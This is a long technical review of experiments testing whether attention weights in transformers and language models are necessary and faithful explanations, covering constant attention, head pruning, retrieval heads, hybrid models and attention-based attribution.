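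CoLA also has a large effect on the average. The mean relative drop for RoBERTa-base is 9.5% over all six tasks and 4.5% without CoLA. This is partly because CoLA is scored with a correlation, which is 0 for guessing, while guessing on SST-2 gives an accuracy of about 0.5. As a share of the score above chance, the loss is about 10% instead of 4% on SST-2, and 20% instead of 12% on MNLI. The abstract's phrase "competitive performance" is fair for the tagging results but generous for grammar and inference.

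The identity row helps separate the effect of mixing in general from the effect of mixing that depends on the input. Constant attention closes 92% of the gap between identity and learned attention in tagging names, and all of it in tagging parts of speech. It closes about 64% on SST-2 and 63% on CoLA, but only 40% on MNLI. In RoBERTa-large, the figures for SST-2 and MNLI are 38% and 19%. The MRPC scores are too close to those of a model that always gives the more common answer to be informative. Neighbouring words often reveal whether a word is a name, and a fixed attention pattern can include them. In inference tasks such as MNLI, the words that need comparing are in different places in every sentence pair, so attention averaged over many pairs cannot match their positions.

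Hassid and colleagues also tested replacing only some of the heads. To rank the heads, they trained a temporary classifier that blended each head's learned matrix with its constant one, in proportions set during training. They then replaced the heads that relied least on the learned matrix. With half the heads constant, most models performed about as well as before, and some performed slightly better.

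Across the six models, the higher the original average score, the larger the relative drop, which Hassid and colleagues take as a hint that better models make better use of attention. Six models from three families are thin evidence for a trend, but the RoBERTa results support the idea. On MNLI, the large version scores higher than the base version with the original attention (0.81 against 0.78) but slightly lower once the input-dependent weights are removed (0.68 against 0.69). However, the large version also has 24 layers instead of 12, so errors from the altered layers have more chances to build up.

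### Why shuffling did so much more damage

The two experiments disagree less than they seem to, because constant attention keeps each head's usual attention pattern. Hassid and colleagues saw a diagonal pattern in about 90% of their constant matrices, with tokens attending mainly to themselves or their neighbours. About 40% of the heads put most of their weight on the marker tokens. For such heads, the average matrix is close to what the model would have computed, whereas shuffling moves the weight to positions the head has rarely used. The patterns also depend little on which texts are averaged. Matrices from MNLI's texts worked almost as well on the other tasks as matrices from each task's own texts.

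The experiments also differ in which vectors they use to predict the answer. Vashishth and colleagues used the marker token's final vector. The classifier of Hassid and colleagues used a learned average over all positions at every layer (or, for tagging, each token's own vectors), so it had direct access to the words even when attention moved no information between them. This explains the 0.63 on MNLI with identity matrices. The recurrent inference models fell to chance when uniform weights cut off the hypothesis, but here the words of both sentences still reach the classifier. If the classifier had used only the marker, identity matrices would have given it the same vector for every text, and it could have done no better than guessing. We therefore cannot assume that the 8% applies to a fine-tuned BERT that predicts from its marker token.

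The third difference is that Hassid and colleagues trained a new classifier on the altered vectors, while the fine-tuned BERT's classifier had not been trained on vectors produced with shuffled weights.

Neither experiment shows whether the weights rank the words correctly. Hassid and colleagues suggest that explanations from attention matrices may not be crucial to a model's success, which seems right for many heads. But a head can be replaceable and still have accurate weights. If a head always attends to the previous token, constant attention can replace it perfectly, and its weights still correctly show where its output came from. They explain any particular prediction poorly, because they would be the same for every text.

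### Self-attention and cross-attention in translation

Translation transformers use self-attention to process the source sentence and cross-attention to draw on it during translation, so the two can be compared within a single model. *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) describes models trained with attention weights that followed a bell curve around a fixed position. In self-attention, the curve was centred on the token itself or a neighbour. A head centred on the previous token gave that token a weight of 0.40, the tokens on either side of it 0.24 each, and the next token out in each direction 0.05.

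For cross-attention, they guessed the position of the relevant source word by multiplying the output word's position by the average ratio of source to target length. They centred the curve there or one position to either side. The table gives BLEU scores. The last column is for a model with fixed self-attention and one learned cross-attention head, in the final decoder layer.

| Translation | All learned | Self-attention fixed | Self- and cross-attention fixed | One learned cross-attention head |
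|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German (small) | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| German–English (small) | 34.4 | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.3 |
| English–Japanese | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| English–Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Romanian–English | 33.1 | 32.8 | 26.2 | 31.7 |
| English–German (large) | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English–French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

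Replacing all learned self-attention with fixed, position-based patterns lowers BLEU by 0.3 on average, and doing the same to cross-attention lowers it by another 6.9. Restoring one learned cross-attention head recovers 5.0 of those points. The drop is largest for Japanese, where scores fall by about half in both directions, compared with 12% for French. Word order is a plausible reason, since English and Japanese put the verb in different places and attention based on position will often land on the wrong word. The French dataset is also nearly fifty times larger, so word order may not fully explain the difference.

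The model still needs to mix information between source words, even if it does so the same way for every sentence. In experiments by You and colleagues, removing self-attention from the English–Romanian model altogether lowered the BLEU score from 33.0 to 27.0, while replacing it with fixed patterns lowered the score only to 32.9. With only one cross-attention head, removing self-attention halved the score, from about 30 to 15. Models with fixed patterns also seem to rely more on their feed-forward layers. Removing those layers from a four-layer model lowered the score by 3.2 BLEU with fixed self-attention and by 1.8 with learned self-attention.

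You et al. also grouped English–German sentences by length. With fixed self-attention, the gap to the ordinary model was about the same at all lengths, but with fixed cross-attention it grew with sentence length. The uniform-weight experiments on recurrent translators could not show whether length matters, but this comparison within one dataset suggests that it does, at least in transformers.

*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) replaced learned attention with fixed patterns in seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer, leaving the decoder and cross-attention unchanged. The patterns included attention to the current, previous and next tokens and to the wider context on each side. With 2.9 million training sentences, this lowered the English–German BLEU score from 25.02 to 24.63, and fixing the eighth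 head as well gave 24.64. With little training data, the fixed patterns did better than learned attention, by 3.0 BLEU points for Vietnamese–English, probably because the model did not have to learn the patterns from few examples.

Without a learned head, fixed encoder attention made models worse at choosing the sense of an ambiguous word, though BLEU changed little. Raganato and colleagues tested whether models prefer the correct translation of an ambiguous German word to a wrong one. With seven fixed heads and one learned head, accuracy on one test set was 83.4%, about the same as the ordinary model's 83.1%. Disabling the learned head lowered it to 81.6%, and in a model with a single decoder layer from 79.3% to 76.1%. Choosing a word's sense often depends on a clue that could be anywhere in the sentence, and positional patterns miss such clues. Disabling the head that copies the previous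 token had a larger effect on BLEU, lowering it by about 3 points in the six-layer English–German model, compared with 0.6 for the learned head.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig pruned heads from a large trained English–French transformer with 16 heads per layer and a BLEU score of 36.05. Removing a single encoder head changed the score significantly for only eight of the 96 heads, and four of those removals improved it. They then reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. This lowered BLEU by at most 1.3 in the encoder's self-attention layers and by less than 0.1 in the decoder's. In the cross-attention layers, the loss was at most 0.24 in the first four but 13.6 in the last, so the model's dependence on cross-attention is concentrated near the output.

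The large drop measures how much the trained English–French transformer relied on the 15 removed heads, but it does not show that translation needs them. That model had learned to use all 16 heads before the 15 were removed. You et al. instead trained a model with only one cross-attention head, in its last layer, and it lost only about 2 BLEU on average.

Michel and colleagues also removed heads from whole models, in order of how sensitive the loss was to each. The share they could remove without a noticeable drop varied with the task:

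| Task | Model | Heads removable |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 60% |
| CoLA, MRPC | BERT | 50% |
| MNLI | BERT | 40% |
| English–French translation | Translation transformer | 20% |

The tasks fall in roughly the same order as they did for uniform attention in recurrent models, with sentiment first and translation last. However, the translation figure comes from a different architecture, and MRPC, which has two input texts, ties with CoLA, which has one. The differences between tasks are also much smaller here than in the recurrent models.

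In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned attention heads by multiplying each head's output by a learned gate and penalizing open gates during training. In an English–Russian model, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.15. When they put gates on all three kinds of attention, training removed encoder heads first. The most heavily pruned model kept 5 heads in the encoder, 9 in the decoder's self-attention and 12 in cross-attention, and scored 28.9 BLEU, compared with 29.6 for the original model.

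The encoder heads that survived longest had recognisable roles. Some attended to an adjacent token at least 90% of the time. Others followed grammatical relations. One of these linked a verb to its direct object in 78% of cases, compared with 41% for always guessing the most common distance. The model kept grammatical heads even though Raganato and colleagues could fix every encoder head by position. Training probably explains this difference too. A model trained without grammatical heads can learn to recover the same information elsewhere, for instance in a deep decoder, while one trained with them depends on them. The roles therefore describe how a particular trained model works, and a BLEU score from a differently trained model cannot disprove that description.

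### Constant attention in newer language models

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, measured this effect of training directly. They used language models that predict the next word and can attend only to the text so far. In a model with 124 million parameters, they picked the heads whose weights varied least between texts and replaced each with its average pattern, at different points in training. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose by these amounts when a quarter of the heads became constant:

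| Time of replacement | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 25% to 60% of the way through training | 0.66–0.72% |
| 75% of the way through | 0.94% |
| After training | 8.17% |

The same intervention reduces performance about twelve times as much when the model cannot adjust to it through training. The drop measured after training is therefore a poor estimate of how many heads need input-dependent weights.

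Replacing the attention weights with constant averages in the half of the heads that varied least, midway through training, raised perplexity by 2.5%. Pruning the same heads raised it by 3.0%, and using constant averages in randomly chosen heads raised it by 3.6%. So even in heads with stable weights, fixed mixing works better than none, and the choice of heads matters. The heads that varied least spread their attention widely. Within the same layers, they put 19% of their weight on the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the other heads.

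Larger models gave similar results. Making a quarter of the heads constant in a billion-parameter model raised perplexity by 0.5%, and making half of them constant raised it by 2.0%. After fine-tuning on SST-2, both versions were within half a point of the ordinary model's accuracy. Li and colleagues also made 10% of the heads constant in Qwen3-4B without further training, which lowered average accuracy on five tasks by 0.4 points. Replacing 20% or 30% lowered it further.

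These tests leave at least half of the heads untouched, so they are milder than replacing every matrix. When Hassid and colleagues replaced every matrix, performance fell more on predicting hidden words than on classification. They attributed this to specialisation, because the models had been trained to predict hidden words and had less room to adapt. As evidence, they showed that ELECTRA, a transformer trained on a different task, lost much less. But ELECTRA predicted hidden words so badly before the replacement that its score also had less room to fall. The experiment leaves open whether predicting words requires input-dependent attention more than classification does.

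Attention weights can also depend on the input without being learned. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) tests a variant that freezes the query and key matrices at their random starting values. Its attention weights still change with the text, and it performs nearly as well as an ordinary transformer at language modelling. Another variant uses the same random attention weights for every text, and it falls behind as the task requires more retrieval from the input. Retrieval therefore seems to depend more on having attention weights that change with the text than on training the query and key matrices.

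The need for input-dependent weights also develops during training. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged attention by word instead of by position, measuring how much weight one word typically gives another across a large body of text. They then replaced every head of the Pythia language models with its average at successive stages of training. Early in training, this left the loss unchanged at all three sizes they tested, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The replacement began to raise the loss around the time the models started continuing patterns from earlier in the same text, and the increase grew as training went on.

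## Text-generating language models: copying from the prompt and recalling from memory

Fixed attention patterns seem to hurt a transformer most when it has to retrieve something from its input. Language models such as Llama and Qwen copy some answers from the prompt and recall others from training, so researchers can compare the two within a single model. Removing a few dozen attention heads can destroy a model's ability to copy from the prompt while leaving its recall from training almost intact.

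### One stack for every task

A translation transformer has an encoder for the source and a decoder for the output, while these language models use a single stack of layers for both. The prompt and the answer form one sequence, and each position can attend to itself and to all earlier positions. To choose the next token, the model converts the final vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the process.

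A text-generating language model receives every task as a prompt and answers by generating text. For sentiment classification, the prompt contains the review and asks for its sentiment, and the model outputs a word such as "positive". For translation, the prompt contains the source sentence, and for question answering, it contains the passage and the question.

This removes most of the architectural differences behind the earlier results. No second text has only one route to the output, and the query is not constant. At the last position, each head computes its query from a vector that can already reflect the instruction, the question and the words generated so far.

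Tasks differ in where the answer comes from. If the task is to repeat an invented passphrase from the prompt, the passphrase has to get from its place in the prompt to the last position, and in a pure transformer only attention can move it. If the task is to name the country Paris belongs to, the answer is already in the model's parameters, probably mostly in the feed-forward layers. Recall still needs some attention to bring "Paris" to the last position.

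### The heads that copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for attention heads that copy information from the prompt. They used needle-in-a-haystack tests, which put one sentence (the needle) into a long unrelated text and ask about it. In one test, the needle was a statement that eating a sandwich in Dolores Park is the ideal way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. They counted a head as copying a token if, when the model output that token, the head's largest attention weight was on the same token in the needle. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies.

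Over about 600 tests per model, only 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a "retrieval head", and 45 to 73% never copied anything. The pattern held in four model families. Fine-tuned models used nearly the same retrieval heads as their base models, so these heads seem to develop during pretraining.

When Wu and colleagues masked the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. A model with some retrieval heads masked might mention the sandwich but omit the park. When all the retrieval heads were masked, it gave fluent but invented answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

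In Mistral-7B, masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads had no significant effect. On three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, masking retrieval heads made little difference when the model answered directly. It lowered performance considerably when the model wrote out its reasoning first, probably because each step has to refer back to the question and earlier steps.

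Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the test with random five-character passphrases, which no model could have seen in training. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, 4 to 9% of heads qualified as retrieval heads. Masking the 87 retrieval heads of OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads did not change it. But which heads are selected depends on the detection method. Bayram's main method checks where each head's largest attention weight falls at the start of the answer, and a stricter one measures attention throughout the answer. The sets of heads they selected overlapped by only 22% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2.

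The result of a comparison with random heads also depends on which heads are drawn. *HeadMem* (2026) compares 16 detected heads with 23 random sets of 16 from the same layers. The detected heads mattered more than every random set in Qwen2.5-7B, but in Llama-3.1-8B three random sets did at least as much damage. The five most harmful random sets were the only five that contained one of two particular heads. A single random set is therefore a weak control, because chance determines whether it includes such a head.

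Fixed lists of retrieval heads have another weakness, because the heads that retrieve change from one output token to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), masking the heads active at a given step hurt retrieval more than masking the same number of heads that ranked highest overall. Some other abilities also depend on a few heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by about 41%, compared with 6% for five random heads.

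### When the answer is not a copy

Wu and colleagues' score requires the attended token and the output token to match. This works for passphrases but misses heads that retrieve by meaning, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) also points out. For example, if a text associates a woman called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower and the model has to infer her name from that clue, a useful head could attend to "Eiffel Tower" and push the output towards "Yuki".

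Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore score heads by what they add to the answer. For the correct token $y$, the contribution of position $j$ through one head is

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\; u_y^\top W_O v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the value vector, $W_O$ converts it into the head's output, and $u_y$ is the direction that raises the score of $y$. The formula corresponds to weight times polarity score in a text classifier, and attention is again only the first factor. In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the score of "Yuki", while another gives it a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3.

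Gema and colleagues disabled a head by replacing its query with an average query. The head still attended to the text, but it could no longer adapt its weights to the question, much like a classifier with a constant query. The table shows the effect of disabling 50 heads in Qwen3-8B. In NoLiMa, the needles share few or no words with the questions. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong hides stories like those in bAbI in long texts.

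| Test | Intact model | Highest-scoring heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa (word overlap with the answer) | 0.401 | 0.000 | close to 0.401 |
| MuSiQue (accuracy) | 0.55 | 0.08 | within 0.05 of intact |
| BABILong (accuracy) | 0.62 | 0.20 | within 0.05 of intact |

Under the same treatment, the models recalled facts from memory and did simple arithmetic about as well as before. The NoLiMa score was 0.292 after 50 heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' method were disabled.

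Ranking heads by attention without the matching requirement closes about half of that gap. When Gema and colleagues kept their own procedure but ranked heads only by attention to the needle, disabling the top 50 lowered the score to 0.148. They compared this ranking with their original one across six models. Disabling the heads it selected did less damage in three models, about the same in two, and more in Gemma-3-27B when they disabled at least 20 heads. Attention to the right passage is thus a useful sign that a head matters, but the head's contribution is usually more reliable.

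### A knowledge test that also requires fetching

Some benchmarks require both recalling facts from memory and copying from the prompt. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The model has to answer with a letter, so it must also find the letter next to the option it selects.

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced this step in Llama-3.1-8B. One head collects the content of each option at the line break that ends it. A head in the next layer then attends from the end of the prompt to these line breaks, giving most weight to the one after the correct option. In a pruned version of the model, removing either head lowered MMLU accuracy from 66% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Scores on other knowledge tests, which don't require answering with a letter, stayed at 39%.

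This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who masked retrieval heads and saw little change in direct answers on MMLU. The difference is partly because Bick and colleagues used a pruned model. They had removed all later layers and all the other heads in the last two remaining layers, so no other head could take over. In the full model, removing the same heads had a milder effect on a different test, looking up one of 20 listed words. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the first head and to 62% without the second. Wu and colleagues also selected heads that copy a sentence, and these may not be the heads that find a letter.

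A reader who sees a heavy weight on a line break in a heatmap would probably dismiss it, even though the vector at that position contains the chosen option.

### Removing attention from mixed models

Many recent models combine attention with recurrent layers, which some papers call linear attention. Like an LSTM, these layers compress everything read so far into a fixed-size state. They need little compute on long texts, but a fixed-size state stores exact details poorly. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers. Removing attention from such a model still leaves the recurrent layers to carry information from the prompt, whereas a pure transformer has no other route.

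In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) did this to three mixed models, all of which scored 0% on needle tests. One of them, Jamba, lost about 42 points of accuracy on MMLU but only 6.6 on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks that includes sentiment classification and textual entailment. In the recurrent inference models of 2019, uniform attention cut off the hypothesis and accuracy fell to chance, whereas Jamba's recurrent layers can still carry both sentences to the output.

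Michalak and Abreu also tried a version of uniform attention in RecurrentGemma-2B, giving every token of the needle the same weight while the model wrote its answer. The needle score fell from 50.3% to 3.7%, the same as when the model could not attend to the needle at all. They doubt that this was a good test. In the unaltered model, the first output step put the most weight on the needle token due next, and this peak probably moves along the needle as the answer grows. Equal weights remove the peak and with it the order of the words, much as uniform weights did in translation.

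Smaller models lose much more than retrieval. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed either all the attention or all the recurrent parts from two models with fewer than a billion parameters. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text.

| Model | Removed | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
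|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | nothing | 0.489 | 0.350 | 0.516 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | attention | 0.214 | 0.000 | 0.341 | 625 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | recurrent | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.268 | 268,337 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | nothing | 0.568 | 0.400 | 0.512 | 5.6 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | attention | 0.228 | 0.000 | 0.369 | 17.7 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | recurrent | 0.224 | 0.030 | 0.265 | 295 |

Removing attention again lowers accuracy less on HellaSwag than on MMLU. But the Qwen accuracies are weak evidence about attention in particular, because removing six random layers lowered the average over five benchmarks about as far as removing the six attention layers (0.206 and 0.210). Skipping a Qwen layer also removes its feed-forward network. The Falcon results isolate attention better, since Borobia and colleagues removed only the attention path from each layer.

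A better test leaves every layer in place and blocks only the flow of information from the passage to the question. Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen3.5-4B in *Balancing Memory Pathways*. The unaltered model answered 30.2% of questions about long texts correctly. Accuracy fell to 5.1% when attention could not reach back from the question to the passage, and to 20.2% when the recurrent state could not carry the passage forward.

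Attention matters most when the model can copy the answer from one place. With attention as the only route, the model kept 63% of its accuracy on questions whose answer appears word for word in the text, and 46% on the others. It kept 60% on questions that need one piece of evidence and 50% on those that need several.

Michalak and Abreu's experiments show that attention is necessary for retrieval, but not that retrieval depends exclusively on it, as they claim. In *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), removing just the earliest recurrent layer cut retrieval accuracy to 0.05 or less, even though all the softmax attention remained. Other recurrent layers determined which entry the attention retrieved, and transplanting their state from another run redirected the retrieval. In these models, the attention weights show where a head retrieved the answer from, but the recurrent layers largely determined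 that location. *The Key Handoff* (2026) even finds that in one task, Nemotron-H does part of the lookup in recurrent layers after the last attention layer, which no attention heatmap could show.

### Finding the passage behind an answer

People who ask a language model about a long document often want to know which passage an answer came from. The obvious method, averaging the attention weights over all heads, mixes the heads that retrieve information from the document with many that do something else.

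Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head its own coefficient. The score of a passage $s$ is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, they hid a random half or so of the context's tokens, recorded how probable the original answer still was, and fitted the coefficients to predict that probability. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. After that, scoring a new answer requires only its attention weights.

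They tested the scores by removing the five highest-scoring passages or tokens and measuring how much the answer's log-probability dropped. The learned combination beat both average attention and gradients on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and did about as well as methods that remove parts of the context dozens of times for each new answer. Average attention worked quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model was asked for the shortest field goal in a report on an American football match and correctly answered 21 yards. The learned scores highlighted tokens related to the answer, while average attention scored a seemingly arbitrary token highest.

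This is fairly strong evidence of faithfulness because the test uses the answer the model gave, whether right or wrong, and hides the removed tokens from every head in every layer. Neighbouring vectors therefore cannot preserve the tokens' content, as they did when researchers deleted a single hidden state from an LSTM classifier. The information was in the attention weights, but a reader could not recover it without knowing which heads to trust. Coefficients learned on a general dataset worked about as well as those learned on the task itself.

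The method adds up separate scores, so it cannot represent cases where either of two passages would have been enough on its own.

The weights of a single attention head are sometimes enough to identify the sentence that supports an answer. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) describes a method for questions whose answer appears in the text. It takes one head from the part of the model responsible for copying answers and ranks sentences by the largest weight the head gives them. If the answer appears several times, the weight may fall on a mention that doesn't support the answer, as with the two mentions of "garden" in the story about John and Sandra.

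### Shifting attention directly

If attention weights drive a model's behaviour, increasing the weight on useful tokens should change the output. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried this in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They added a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all layers and heads:

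$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\exp(e_j + \delta b_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k + \delta b_k)}$$

with $b_j = 1$ for these function tokens and 0 for all others. At the strongest setting, $\delta = 2$, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16 to 24%. That is a modest shift. In a head that gave function tokens 30% of its weight, adding 2 to their scores would raise their share to 76%.

GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse at longer distances. LLaMA-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but doesn't cause it.

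The experiment supports this less firmly than the paper suggests. The paper verifies the shift only at a distance of five tokens, while the null results extend to 90. It also reports the effects as changes in "degradation", which it defines as the fall in average attention with distance. If that definition applies here, the experiment measured another property of the attention weights, and the question about behaviour is still open.

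A second experiment did measure behaviour. It gave each model a prompt stating four facts about people with invented names, and tested whether the model ranked the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials, LLaMA-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10.0%. Attention had fallen by 82% in OPT, 90% in LLaMA and 92% in GPT-2, so the model that kept the most attention also retrieved best. Dangal and Shakya argue that the fall in attention does not predict the retrieval results, and that OPT and LLaMA even show the opposite pattern, but their own figures suggest otherwise. Although three models are too few to establish a link, these results are not evidence against one.

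The results within each model fit their conclusion better. OPT's success rate rose from 36.0% at a distance of 10 tokens to 84.0% at 80, while its average attention fell steeply. The comparison is imperfect because the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance. Still, average attention unsurprisingly tracks retrieval badly, since averaging over all heads would hide the few that retrieve.

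Dangal and Shakya explain the null results by proposing that function tokens contribute through their hidden states and not through the attention they receive. The two are hard to separate, since a hidden state can influence later positions only if those positions attend to it. A more cautious reading is that extra attention weight on a vector does not help when the model already gets enough information from that vector.

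### The same heads under a different instruction

A head's usefulness may also change with the task. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) told five models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters whether a small network had links from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. Given the same facts, one instruction asked whether a path runs from A through B to C, and the other asked whether A links directly to C. They then slightly changed the output of selected heads and measured the response in later parts of the model. The pattern of influence changed with the instruction in all five models. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, one head's influence on a later head more than doubled between instructions.

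Their evidence that the same heads respond to different facts comes only from Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B. The written instruction was to report fact 1, but an edit to the model's early activations made it behave as if the instruction had named fact 2. Between them, this edit and its reverse switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers, while random edits of the same kind switched none. After the edit, two later heads they tracked responded mainly to fact 2. Fact 2's share of the two heads' responses rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma, and by 69 and 92 in Qwen.

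However, restoring either head to its original output undid only 0.6 to 1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer. The heads clearly reflected which fact the model was using, but neither alone was responsible for the answer. A single head's heatmap could therefore highlight the right fact without showing that the model needed that head.

Mohapatra and Bassett measured the heads' outputs, not their attention weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the weights moved from one fact to the other. If the weights did move, they would be changing with the task, which would help explain why Cohen-Wang and colleagues could use the same coefficient for a head on different tasks.

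### Tokens that attract attention but add little

An attention head must distribute all its weight across the available tokens, even when it has nothing to retrieve. In many language models, much of that weight then goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Dangal and Shakya measured this effect unintentionally. At a distance of exactly 100 tokens, their sampling often selected the start of the text, and average attention in LLaMA-1B rose to 3.7 times its value at a distance of five tokens.

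The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector contains nothing from the rest of the prompt. Many models start every prompt with the same marker, which makes this vector identical each time. Attending to it can then only add a fixed vector, scaled by the attention weight. If the value vector is also close to zero, as it was for the end token in translation transformers, the head adds almost nothing.

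The weight on a sink is still informative because it shows how little the head takes from everything else. When Wu and colleagues' models invented an answer without any masking, the retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token. Leaving the sink out of a heatmap and rescaling the other weights would hide this. If a head gives 0.90 to the first token, 0.08 to a sentence in the document and 0.02 to the rest, rescaling makes the sentence appear to have 80% of the attention instead of 8%.

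Punctuation and line breaks need separate treatment from the first token because they come later in the text and can collect information from the words before them. Discarding them too would have removed the line breaks that Llama used to find its answers on MMLU.

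## What the early negative results do and do not show

The negative findings of 2019 may matter beyond text classification, even though models often need attention less there than in other tasks. Many film-review classifiers do almost as well with a plain average, while a language model cannot copy a passphrase from its prompt without attention. But the 2019 tests were not limited to text classification, and attention weights are not necessarily faithful just because a model needs them.

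### The tasks in the 2019 papers

Serrano and Smith tested only classification, on four datasets with five or ten labels. Jain and Wallace used twelve datasets: seven for binary classification, SNLI for inference, and CNN and three bAbI tasks for question answering. Wiegreffe and Pinter used only the binary classification datasets, for brevity and to follow the conclusions they were answering. They dropped the dataset of tweets about drug reactions because some tweets were no longer available, which left six datasets.

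None of the three papers tested translation or any other generation task. Jain and Wallace say attention is perhaps most common in such tasks, but their impression was that researchers there put little emphasis on interpretability. That impression is debatable, since Bahdanau and colleagues inspected the weights in the paper that introduced attention for translation. Serrano and Smith also cite two examples of people using attention to explain or debug a system's decisions, and both are about translation.

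Serrano and Smith chose classification partly because they used decision flips to measure importance, and these are too easy to cause in translation to be informative. They also chose it because interpretability researchers were particularly interested in explaining it.

Vashishth and colleagues wrote that the negative conclusions rested mostly on text classification. They were right by number of datasets, since eleven of the sixteen in the two critical papers are for single-text classification. Later surveys distinguished more sharply between task types. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) presents the gate argument as justifying Jain and Wallace's observations, and *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that attention is consistent with measures of feature importance when a task has two input texts.

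Jain and Wallace's correlations do not fit that division, because they were lower in question answering than on most of the classification datasets. Vashishth and colleagues tested feature importance by zeroing one weight at a time. This tests whether the top weight matters, while a rank correlation tests the order of all the words, so both results can be right. The focus on classification therefore helps explain why shuffling the weights so often had little effect, but it cannot explain the weak correlations.

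### The argument from dispensability

When Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", they were deciding which datasets could test attention at all. In their conference slides, Wiegreffe and Pinter state the premise behind the phrase: if attention is a faithful explanation, it should be necessary for good performance. Written out in full, the argument is:

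1. On some datasets, a model with uniform weights performs as well as one with learned weights.
2. Learned weights are therefore unnecessary for good performance on those datasets.
3. Weights that faithfully explain a model's predictions must be necessary for good performance.
4. The learned weights on those datasets are therefore not a faithful explanation, and testing them further is pointless.
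5. Failed tests on those datasets are therefore no evidence against attention where it is necessary.

If almost any weights give the right answer, training does little to make them rank the words well, so it is reasonable to conclude that a failure on news topics need not carry over to question answering. The weak point is the premise that weights can be faithful only if they are necessary for the right answer.

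Suppose a classifier reads three-word reviews such as "a superb film". The opinion word has a polarity score of 3 or −3 and a learned weight of 0.8, and the other two words each have a polarity score of 0 and a weight of 0.1. The output score for this review is 2.4. Uniform weights would give 1 and still label every such review correctly, so the learned weights aren't needed to get the right label. They do accurately reflect which word matters most to the output, since deleting "superb" lowers the score to 0, while deleting "film" only raises it to 2.7.

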